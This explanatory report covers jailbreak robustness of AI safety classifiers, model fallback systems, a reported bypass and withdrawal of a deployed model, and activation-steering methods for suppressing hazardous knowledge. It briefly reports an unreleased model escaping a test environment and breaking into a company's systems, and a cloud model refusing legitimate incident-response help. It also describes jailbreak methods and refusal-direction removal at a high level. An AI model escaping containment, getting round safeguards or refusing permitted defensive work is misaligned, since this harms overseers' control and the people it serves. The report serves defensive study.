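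The evidence that the final system is more robust is even weaker. If it were no better than the cascade, there would be about a one in two chance that testers found at most one serious flaw in 198,000 attempts. If it were no better than the first-generation design, the chance would be about one in nine. Both figures assume the attempts were independent, which they were not. The testing rules also changed between rounds.

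### What "no universal jailbreak" meant

Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak, which had to produce harmful answers to all eight test questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model graded each answer against a list of technical details drawn from an unguarded model's answers, and an answer counted as harmful if it earned at least half the unguarded model's score. A "high-risk vulnerability", the serious flaw counted in the table, had to produce harmful answers to more than five of the questions.

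The one serious flaw in the final system, which took 30 hours to find, therefore let through answers to six or seven of the eight questions, even though it did not count as a universal jailbreak.

Sharma and colleagues justify the strict definition on the grounds that building a weapon takes many steps, and a beginner who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one needs reliable help with nearly all of them. Suppose an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, about the success rate of the best participant in the 2025 test. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting ten detailed answers in a row is 0.6^10, or 0.6%. A universal jailbreak removes the independence, because whatever works for the first step works for the rest. The definition fits beginners better than experts, who may need help with only one step.

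No participant in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for the cascade either, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert testers outside the programme found one, with considerable effort and automated tools.

### Outside tests in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has probably tested more of these defences than any other outside group. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* records weaknesses in every system its staff examined. But the later of two models released six months apart took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the earlier one. Computer Weekly reported that the institute needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak in earlier generations of models and several hours in later ones.

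UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* describes an automated attack that defeated two of the strongest defences in use. Against Constitutional Classifiers, the attack raised the average score on a set of harmful biology questions from 0% to 25.5%, and to 68% when combined with basic prompting methods. One run cost about $330 and took 660,000 requests. Against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5, the average score reached 75.6%, for about $210 and 800,000 requests. These prices exclude labour. The institute spent months developing the attack, and a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. The institute ran the OpenAI test on accounts that were exempt from bans. Ordinary accounts would probably have been banned after so many blocked requests.

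People have succeeded with far fewer requests. In the spring of 2026, UK AISI's experts took six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not check the final version. The institute also found universal cyber jailbreaks for the next model, GPT-5.6, in every round of testing before release, according to OpenAI's documentation as reported by the security vendor Penligent. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

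A cheaper kind of test gave a very different result for the same model. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tried 1,500 combinations of widely known methods on four models in July 2026 for the research organization FAR.AI. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of five fields, such as chemical weapons or cyber attacks. They found no universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5, but hundreds for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding one by random search would have cost an attacker an average of about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

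The two sets of results for GPT-5.6 are compatible because Timm and colleagues used only fixed attacks. They deliberately excluded attacks that adapt to the target's responses, as those of a determined person or UK AISI's program would. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found the same difference between fixed and adaptive attacks across 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most attacks and almost all fixed disguises, and most of the successes came from adaptive attacks. Passing a test with fixed attacks therefore shows that a classifier stops people who copy a method from the internet, but it is little evidence that the classifier stops anyone more persistent.

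The newest outside figures are from November 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that one attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeds at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would be 13% for Astra and 44% for Neon. Like most outside tests, this one measures a whole service, so it can't show how much of the protection comes from classifiers and how much from trained refusals.

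### A capability behind a filter

The main criticism of classifiers is that they leave the capability in the model, so anyone who gets past them can use it without rebuilding it.

Getting around the filter can make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two jailbreaks of the kind that had defeated the first-generation classifiers on difficult but harmless science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. They do not treat this as dependable protection, because the loss varied so much that attackers could probably find jailbreaks that reduce accuracy less. This may already have happened in cyber security, where Penligent reports that the jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 appeared to leave the model's performance on public hacking tests intact.

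Defenders answer that a filter doesn't have to be perfect if attacks on it are slow, expensive and easy to notice. Anthropic expects people to find jailbreaks for all its models and aims to discover the serious ones first. After its public test, the company said participants had two advantages over real attackers. An automatic grader told them at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try it in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal service it could investigate users who kept triggering them and retrain the classifiers once it knew of a weakness. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes such repairs after US and UK government testers found flaws, some in classifiers already in service.

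UK AISI partly agrees. It doubts that better classifiers alone can stop its automated attack, and recommends that operators look for suspicious patterns across many exchanges instead of judging each one separately. An attack that needs 660,000 requests should stand out, unless the attacker can spread it over many accounts. An expert who works for six hours is much harder to spot, and monitoring may identify that person only after the model has answered. The defenders' reply is still a good one for a temporary switch on a hosted model, because the operator needs the filter to work only until the danger has passed and can repair it in the meantime.

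## What happened when a deployed model was given a degraded mode?

Anthropic deployed such filters on a large scale on June 9, 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5. If one of the model's classifiers blocks a request, a less capable model, at first Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Fable 5 therefore has a degraded mode for a few dangerous subjects, while the rest of the service runs normally. Three days after the launch, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw the whole model, because officials believed users could get around the classifiers.

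### One model under two names

In April, Anthropic gave its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected cyber defenders and providers of critical software, through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, describes two versions of that model's successor, built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 has classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (collecting a model's answers to train a competing model). Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biologists, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cyber safeguards still on.

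The classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. In the other sessions, according to Anthropic, Fable 5 performs effectively as well as Mythos 5. The collateral loss is therefore small for most users, but not for specialists. The security firm CovertSwarm wrote in *Claude Fable 5* that for anyone doing security work "that 5% is the job". A low average can hide this. Hypothetically, if biologists and security staff accounted for 3% of sessions and triggered the classifiers in 90% of them, while everyone else triggered them in 2% of theirs, the overall rate would be only 4.6%.

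Mike Famulare, a disease modeller at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that Anthropic's programming tool switched him to Opus 4.8 at the start of nearly every session. This happened even when he had typed only "hello!", according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. The classifiers also check material that users do not type, such as saved memory and files, which could explain some such cases, though Famulare said the tool had read no files.

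### The tests before launch

Anthropic ran Fable 5 through a set of offensive cyber tasks, and the classifiers kept it from making any progress. For these runs, the company set Fable 5 to block requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8, and nobody tried to evade the safeguards. The result therefore shows that the classifiers recognize undisguised requests, but not how much help a user gets from the fallback model.

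Other tests did involve attackers. Participants in a reward programme found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Outside testers also found none that worked on long agent tasks, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first round. Another outside partner sent single harmful requests about cyber attacks, plain or disguised with one of 30 public jailbreak methods, and Fable 5 complied with none.

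Anthropic also built an automated attacker that had 400 turns to complete a short offensive task and could rewind or start again whenever the classifiers stopped it. Fable 5 resisted the attacker better than the company's earlier public models. Most of the tasks were simple, some no harder than encrypting files on a remote server. Anthropic had not yet seen a jailbreak succeed on more complex and realistic tasks.

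Anthropic began keeping all traffic on Mythos-class models, including business customers' traffic, for 30 days to help it detect any jailbreaks that got through.

### What happens during a fallback

In Anthropic's apps, Opus answers the blocked request in the same conversation, under a notice that the model has changed. The conversation stays with Opus even if the user changes to a harmless subject. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* warns that a user who switches back may trigger another fallback, because the original request is still in the conversation.

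Developers who build on Fable 5 have to ask for the fallback in every request. Otherwise their program receives a refusal with a code such as "cyber" or "bio". Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that the program also receives a refusal if the fallback model, Opus 4.8, is overloaded. This part of the system therefore fails closed, because the user does not get Fable 5 when the fallback model is unavailable.

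If a classifier stops Fable 5 halfway through an answer, the developer's program keeps the text already written and Opus 4.8 continues from there. The weaker model may therefore benefit slightly from the stronger one's partial answer. When an application runs several agents at once, only the blocked agent switches to Opus 4.8.

Users need to know which model answered to judge how far to rely on the answer. The launch announcement promised a notice for every fallback in the three categories. But Fable 5 also gave deliberately worse answers about building cutting-edge AI, according to the deeplearning.ai article *Behold Mythos!*. Constellation Research described a backlash against the downgrades, after which Anthropic said it would make the switch to Opus 4.8 visible. Anthropic now includes some work on frontier language models among the subjects that trigger a visible fallback.

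### The withdrawal

On the evening of Thursday, June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday, cited a national security threat without giving details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

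The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, described this as the first time the US government had used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

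The response was all or nothing mainly because the order restricted access by nationality, whereas the classifiers block requests by subject. Even a perfect cyber classifier would have let a Canadian use Fable 5 for poetry, which the order forbade. To comply selectively, Anthropic would have needed a reliable way to identify users' nationalities in real time, which it didn't have. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic therefore announced that it was disabling both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

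Anthropic would have struggled to produce a narrower remedy that afternoon, even without the question of nationality. It had no classifier for the reported technique and needed time to train one. It could perhaps have sent every request that touched on software security to Opus 4.8, much as it already did with nearly all biology requests. But programmers routinely look for flaws in code, so this would have rerouted a lot of harmless work. It would also have relied on the kind of safeguard that officials no longer trusted.

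### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic called the bypass narrow and said it essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The Amazon researchers had used it to obtain a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, code that showed how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic later found that several weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and its own Opus 4.8, spotted the same flaws. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce it.

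Administration officials described something much worse, saying that the workaround had opened the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable* (2026) reported that the National Security Agency, which the White House had asked to help review the problem, believed that someone could remove Fable 5's guardrails. Semafor's sources added that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but Nolan noted that the basis for this suspicion was unclear.

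The two sides also disagreed about how Anthropic had reacted. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. According to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Sacks also said that Amodei had told officials the jailbreak was not a serious risk. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic never refused to fix anything and that the first call contained no details.

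To some extent, Anthropic was judging what the researchers had obtained, while officials worried about what someone else could obtain with the same technique. If eight weaker models can produce the same exploit, the demonstration gave an attacker nothing new, but the technique might still have worked on harder tasks. Anthropic says it exposed no ability unique to a Mythos-class model. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask. No official in these reports cited a result that weaker models could not match, so the public evidence favours Anthropic's account.

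### The return on July 1

The government allowed some US organizations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the export controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the withdrawal, with a new classifier that blocked the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic said the model might give some information in the remaining cases, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The company also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

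The 99% applies to one known technique, so it is weak evidence about what a determined attacker could do with a different one. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which affects many more people than the original bypass did.

The dispute had also shown that companies and officials had no common way to judge how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others can find it. If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure. An agreed scale would have given both sides something specific to test, though it would not have settled whether that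 comparison was right.

### Biology opens up again

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all of biology blocked. It later wrote that the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. On August 6 it began replacing the broad classifier with a more selective one, which it announced the next day. To build it, Anthropic rewrote the underlying constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that these changes reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests.

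After the change, Fable 5 could answer most questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology, and help doctors with more of their clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5. Anthropic therefore considered Fable 5 unusable for professional biological research and drug development.

Anthropic kept these subjects blocked because useful and dangerous work can look the same. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The company judged that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon help they could not find elsewhere. It says the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but it gave no figure for how many such requests get through. The 85% therefore measures the gain for harmless users, but not whether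 more harmful or dual-use requests now get through.

### The arrangement in late 2026

Fable 5.1 kept Fable 5's fallbacks. Anthropic continued to release the models in pairs, releasing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Some of the fallback models now have fallbacks of their own. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* sets out the rules for Opus 5 and its successor, Opus 5.5. The table combines those rules with the ones for Fable 5 and 5.1.

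| Model the user chose | Offensive cyber techniques | Dual-use biology | Frontier AI development | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 5 answers | An Opus model answers | An Opus model answers |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers | Blocked |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 answers | No fallback | No fallback | Blocked |

Anthropic thinks Opus 5 needs no biology fallback because it is less capable than Fable 5 at the long research tasks that could create a significant risk. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 also have their own safeguards, so the fallback model may refuse the request too.

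At launch, Anthropic did not charge for requests that the classifiers stopped before Fable 5 had written anything. By September, it was charging for those in biology, distillation and AI development, to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. This makes an automated attack with hundreds of thousands of blocked requests, like the UK institute's, more expensive. Blocked cyber requests remained free because Anthropic charges only in the categories where false alarms are rarest.

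### The fallback model sets the floor

However good the classifier is, a user in degraded mode still has the abilities of the fallback model. Suppose that Fable 5 completes a share F of some dangerous set of tasks, that the fallback model completes a share B, and that the classifier catches a share p of the requests. The share of tasks that the whole service completes is then

A = p · B + (1 − p) · F

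In an invented example, the full model completes 80% of the tasks (F), the fallback model completes 30% (B), and the classifier catches 99% (p). The service then completes 30.5% of the tasks. Raising the classifier's catch rate to 99.9% would lower this only to about 30.1%, whereas using a fallback model that completes 10% of the tasks would lower it to 10.7%. If the service refused instead of using a fallback model, B would be zero and the service would complete 0.8%. The formula assumes that the classifier misses hard and easy tasks equally often, which will not hold against an attacker who looks for the classifier's weak points. Still, once a classifier is good, most of the leakage comes from the fallback model.

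Anthropic's launch test measured Fable 5 with plain refusals, so it left out B. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests, which would put B close to zero for them. But Opus 4.8 could also find the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report, so B was about as high as F in that case. Passing the request to find them to Opus 4.8 would have withheld little unless its own safeguards had blocked it.

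An operator therefore has to test the fallback model on the target capability, and repeat the test whenever it changes the fallback. Moving biology requests from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 gave users better answers but probably also raised the floor. Anthropic did not do the same for cyber requests, because Opus 5 hands the riskier ones to Opus 4.8. As models improve, the operator must either keep an old model running for dangerous subjects or go back to refusing them. A high floor does less harm if attackers can already get the same help from other companies' models.

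### OpenAI's version

OpenAI was already rerouting cyber requests before Fable 5 appeared. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), a guide published in April, describes this in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. When a classifier detects signs of suspicious cyber activity, GPT-5.2, which has weaker cyber skills, handles the entire request. Users see a notice, and developers can find the model's name in the response records. OpenAI confirms that it uses such classifiers and warns that, while it adjusts them, they may affect developers and security professionals.

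Unlike Anthropic's fallback, which applies to a conversation, OpenAI's can apply to a whole account. Vaughan writes that after repeated flags, all of a user's requests go to the weaker model until the user gains trusted access or the restriction expires. This makes it harder to keep probing the classifier, but a programmer who sets off several false alarms loses the stronger model for harmless work. Codex users had reported dozens of false alarms, according to Vaughan.

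Both companies relax the filter for customers they have checked. OpenAI refuses fewer requests from approved defenders who are looking for vulnerabilities, analysing malware or testing fixes, but it still blocks requests for help with stealing credentials or hiding an attack. It has since added two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, whose checks for individuals include identity verification and hardware security keys. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program covers some Opus models, but not Opus 5.5. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved organizations access to its most capable models for internal research.

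### The cost to defenders

Security teams have complained most persistently about these blocks. When Fable 5 returned in July, Luta Security objected that defensive work triggered the new guardrails and was sent to weaker models. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), written for Cisco's security research group, Talos, argues more broadly that a team that asks a hosted model to untangle malware or explain a working exploit may be refused and have to do the work by hand during an attack. The attacker can use an open model that does not refuse.

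Bianco's main example is from July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face asked its usual cloud model to help investigate, but the model refused, which delayed the response while the company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Bianco does not name the model that refused, so the case is evidence about refusals in general, not about Fable 5's fallback. He names Fable among the new models that combine stronger cyber skills with stricter guardrails.

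Anthropic replies that the same request can help a defender or an attacker, and that a classifier often cannot tell who sent it. A fallback at least gives the defender an answer from a capable model, and verified defenders can apply for fewer restrictions. How well this answers Bianco depends on the task. Open models trail the best closed ones by several months in cyber skills, so blocking Fable 5's most advanced abilities limits what attackers can do for a while. But for routine forensic work that open models already do well, the block slows defenders and barely hinders attackers.

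Verification helps only teams that completed it before an attack. Bianco advises organizations to track how often their models refuse and to keep an alternative ready. Hugging Face could change models at short notice because running open models is its business, which is true of few hospitals or banks.

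## Can a capability be suppressed by steering the model's activations?

Classifiers and fallbacks control what goes into a model and what comes out. An operator that holds the weights can also change the model's activations while it computes an answer, which is called activation steering. Steering doesn't change the stored weights, so the operator can start it at one token and stop it at the next. Researchers have tried using it to make a model refuse a subject, or answer as if it had never learned the subject.

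### Finding a direction and using it

The common recipe, which Raj (2026) follows in *How Far Can You Steer?*, starts with two sets of examples that differ in one respect, such as questions about dangerous viruses and ordinary questions. An engineer runs both sets through the model, records the activations at one layer and subtracts one average from the other:

v = mean(h₊) − mean(h₋)

Here h₊ and h₋ are the activation vectors for the two sets. The result, a steering vector, points from the ordinary questions towards the dangerous ones. Real vectors contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the activations average (3, 2) for the dangerous questions and (1, 2) for the ordinary ones, the difference is (2, 0), which becomes v = (1, 0) when scaled to length 1.

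The engineer can then add a multiple of v to every activation vector h, project v out (remove the part of h along v), or clamp it (set the amount of h along v to a fixed value). The amount of h along v is the dot product h · v. The table shows the result of each operation on h = (3, 4), which comes from a question about a dangerous virus, and on the activation vectors from two harmless inputs.

| Operation | Formula | Dangerous virus (3, 4) | Flu vaccine (3, −1) | Poem (0, 5) |
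|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add, with α = −2 | h + αv | (1, 4) | (1, −1) | (−2, 5) |
| Project out | h − (h · v)v | (0, 4) | (0, −1) | (0, 5) |
| Clamp to −5 | h + (−5 − h · v)v | (−5, 4) | (−5, −1) | (−5, 5) |

The vaccine question also has a component of 3 along v, because it too is about viruses, so every operation changes it exactly as much as it changes the dangerous question. Projection leaves the poem unchanged, because the poem has no component along v, but adding and clamping change it too. An engineer can reduce the damage by finding a narrower direction or, as most recent systems do, by steering only when a test detects the forbidden subject.

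### Steering towards refusal

Steering a model towards refusal makes it decline to answer but doesn't remove its knowledge. The examples used to build the steering vector need not involve the forbidden subject. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2025) paired 100 harmless instructions with typical openings of refusals and of helpful answers. They then used principal component analysis, a method similar to subtracting averages, to find the main direction in which the model's activations differed. The resulting vector represents refusal in general, and a model steered with it on every input refuses nearly everything.

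Their method, CAST, therefore uses a further vector c, which represents the subject, to decide when to add the refusal vector v:

h ← h + f(sim(h, proj_c h)) · αv

Here, proj_c h is the part of h along c, and sim is the cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point the same way. The function f is 1 if the similarity passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. With h = (3, 4) and c = (1, 0), the projection is (3, 0) and the similarity is 9 / (5 × 3) = 0.6, so a threshold of 0.5 would trigger the refusal. A search over the training examples picks the layer, the threshold and whether a match is above or below it.

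Lee and colleagues tested seven models on 450 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones. Each cell below gives the percentage of harmful requests the model refused, then the percentage of harmless requests it refused.

| Model | No steering | Refusal vector always on | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 (1.8B) | 46 / 0 | 100 / 96 | 91 / 2 |
| Danube 3 | 46 / 1 | 77 / 46 | 70 / 2 |
| OLMo | 53 / 5 | 93 / 90 | 86 / 6 |
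| Zephyr | 36 / 0 | 99 / 95 | 88 / 7 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19 / 1 | 98 / 92 | 83 / 2 |
| NeuralDaredevil | 26 / 2 | 99 / 99 | 83 / 3 |
| Qwen 1.5 (32B) | 81 / 3 | 84 / 81 | 87 / 3 |

The condition removes nearly all the damage to ordinary use. However, the models still answered between 9% and 30% of the harmful requests, even though none were disguised. The harmless requests were also easy, such as naming two countries that use the euro. CAST checks the condition only once, when the model first reads the prompt, so it would miss an answer that drifts into the forbidden subject later.

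The same method works for single subjects. Lee and colleagues built separate conditions for hate speech, legal opinions, sexual content, crime planning and health advice, and combined them into rules such as "refuse if the request is about hate speech or law". They could also reverse a condition so that the model refused everything except one subject, which is the permission-based default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. The model then refused even subjects missing from the training examples, such as gambling. The restriction worked less well when the permitted subject resembled the others. For example, a model restricted to legal opinions answered more requests on other subjects than one restricted to hate speech.

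*SafeSwitch* relies on a trained probe instead of a similarity test. Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSwitch*, estimate the chance of a harmful answer as a product:

p(harmful answer) = p(harmful request) × p(model complies)

One small network estimates each factor from the model's activations after the model has written three tokens. If the product exceeds 0.5, the software adds a "refusal head", a set of extra weights, to the matrix that turns the last activations into probabilities for the next token. This changes the last step of the computation rather than the activations, but the software can add and remove the weights just as quickly.

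In an early version of the paper, Han and colleagues tested four models of seven to nine billion weights. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, compliance fell from 58–81% to 7–11%. Scores on a trivia test barely changed, but scores on harmless requests that look suspicious, such as questions about violent games, fell by 9 to 24 points. Leaving the refusal head on all the time cut one model's score on these harmless requests from 79 to 2 and more than halved its trivia score.

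The team trained the refusal head on requests from the same two benchmarks it used for testing. Compliance on SORRY-Bench rose from 7% to 30% for one model when the team trained its head only on the other benchmark. For requests unlike those in the training set, compliance is likely to be closer to 30%. The probes also missed harmful requests hidden among harmless ones, a trick that a determined user would try.

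All this assumes that refusal can be separated by subject. Siu, Henry and colleagues (2025) tested this in *REPIT* from the attacker's side, by removing refusals. They found that a model's refusal directions for different harmful subjects overlap heavily, so a vector made from one subject also weakens refusals on others. After they subtracted most of the shared part, the remaining vector mainly affected one subject. In five models, 40% to 70% of attacks on that subject succeeded, compared with roughly 10% on other harmful subjects.

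The result suggests that refusal of one subject has its own direction, which is encouraging for a selective switch. It also points to a risk in releasing weights, because anyone who has them can make such a change permanent, and the altered model still looks safe on standard benchmarks. A good general safety score therefore does not show that a refusal switch for one subject still works.

### Sparse autoencoders and hazardous biology

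To suppress knowledge instead of willingness, an engineer needs directions that correspond to particular subject matter. The individual numbers in an activation vector rarely do, because a model packs many concepts into the same numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that unpacks them. It converts an activation vector h into a much longer list of features f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds h from that list:

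f = σ(W_enc · h + b_enc), and ĥ = W_dec · f + b_dec

The function σ sets small values to zero. Training adjusts the weights W and constants b so that ĥ stays close to h while few features are active at once. A feature is useful under that limit only if it captures something that recurs, and many features have a recognizable meaning. Each feature has its own direction, so an engineer can clamp it as in the table above.

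Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried this on two small Gemma models. One of their features responded to text about natural selection and mutation. When they set it to zero, the model still answered a question about antibiotic resistance in bats correctly, with over 99% probability. The model changed its answer only when they clamped the feature to about −20, and it then gave one particular wrong answer with the same confidence. Zeroing the feature had evidently not removed the knowledge, and the large negative value disrupted the computation.

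A clamped model may give a confident wrong answer without warning. Users may find this worse than a refusal, which shows them that something is switched off.

Farrell and colleagues suppressed many of the WMDP biology answers by clamping ten or more features, but this damaged unrelated knowledge at least as much as RMU, a method that trains a model's activations away from their normal values on hazardous text. Their clamp acted on every token where a chosen feature was active, whatever the text was about. Later versions added a test to decide when to clamp.

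*SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dynamic guardrail" that measures the share of tokens in a prompt that activate any of the chosen biology features. If the share exceeds a threshold, set so that 95% of ordinary encyclopedia texts stay below it, the software clamps all the chosen features on every token. Otherwise it changes nothing. In the paper's comparison, clamping without this test could suppress as much hazardous knowledge, but the model lost more general knowledge.

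*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues, 2025) tested two simpler variants. "Clamp Prime" ignores very weak activations. "Refusal Clamp" monitors the biology features but clamps only a single different feature, which an automatic labelling tool had linked to refusal. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) applies a similar idea to cyber knowledge, redirecting the activations when a gate opens. The share removed in the table again counts only accuracy above chance.

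| Method | WMDP subject | WMDP before and after | Share removed | MMLU before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farrell's clamping, rerun by Muhamed and colleagues | Biology* | 100 → 59.2 | 54% | 100 → 99.0 |
| Dynamic guardrail | Biology* | 100 → 29.6 | 94% | 100 → 99.3 |
| Clamp Prime | Biology | 58.6 → 29.9 | 86% | 57.1 → 55.2 |
| Refusal Clamp | Biology | 58.6 → 27.2 | 94% | 57.1 → 53.5 |
| Gated redirection | Cyber | 43.1 → 26.5 | 92% | 58.9 → 58.1 |

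*Both tests include only questions that the unaltered model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the options.

On these tests, steering removes most of the measurable knowledge. RMU scored 50.0 on the same questions as the dynamic guardrail and 31.5 on the same questions as the two clamps. The MMLU figures make the dynamic guardrail look better than it is, though, because they come from 305 questions on history, geography, computer science and human aging. They don't measure how much harmless biology knowledge was removed along with the hazardous kind. The models were also small, with two billion weights in the biology tests and seven billion in the cyber test.

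In *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026), the test does nearly all the work. Their system, ARIA, trains a simple detector on SAE features and checks it as the model writes. When the detector fires, the software makes the model answer "I don't know." Accuracy on the WMDP cyber questions fell well below that of models altered by training, while MMLU stayed within 1% of the original. Li, Duan and colleagues also prove two limits:

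average leakage ≤ (detector's miss rate) × (largest possible leakage)

average collateral loss ≤ (detector's false-alarm rate) × (largest possible loss)

A detector that misses 2% of hazardous inputs can thus leak at most 2% of the maximum on average. But that miss rate applies only to a fixed set of inputs, and an attacker looks for inputs outside it. If ARIA returns a fixed answer instead of steering, it is in effect a classifier that reads activations, much like the probes in Anthropic's filters, and its protection likewise depends on how well it detects hazardous inputs.

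Clamping leaves the knowledge in the weights, as Farrell and colleagues acknowledge. *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (2026) tested whether that knowledge could be recovered, using 91 cases in which clamping made a model answer a WMDP biology question wrong that it normally got right in every order of the options. Adjusting the activations after the clamp restored the correct answer in all 91 cases, and in 90 of them without reactivating the clamped features. This may overstate how much knowledge survives, because unrestricted changes to the activations could in principle make the model give any of the four answers. The method also requires direct access to the activations, which users of a hosted model don't have.

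Khoriaty and colleagues attacked the models through the prompt alone, using an automated search for a string of characters that would bring back the hazardous answer. Both the clamped model and the RMU model kept producing gibberish. Other researchers had already broken methods like RMU, so the team concluded that its search was too weak to prove much.

### Side effects

Steering with a vector that represents one behaviour usually changes others too. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three open models towards about 50 behaviours, one at a time, and had another model score the answers for 67 behaviours. Steering towards each one significantly changed roughly 22 to 33 others. The typical significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, whereas random vectors changed the scores by about 0.007 points.

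Most of the side effects followed a single pattern, in which answers became either longer and more elaborate or shorter. More troubling for a safety switch, engineers can't reliably predict the side effects by comparing the vectors. The similarity between two steering vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in their effects on each other, and steering with a vector unlike the refusal vector could still affect refusals. Ong and colleagues made better predictions by calculating, before steering, how a change would travel through the later layers. They correctly predicted whether a behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of the major cases.

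Raj measured how much steering reduces general ability in four models of seven to eight billion weights. He tested seven behaviours in both directions on each model, which gave 56 combinations. For each one, he looked for the strongest steering that kept the estimated loss on three general tests within a limit, then checked that setting on new questions. With a limit of one percentage point, only 24 combinations had a usable setting, and only nine of those stayed within the limit on the new questions. With a limit of three points, 40 of 55 did. Raj notes that chance variation in the tests may explain some of the failures at the strictest limit.

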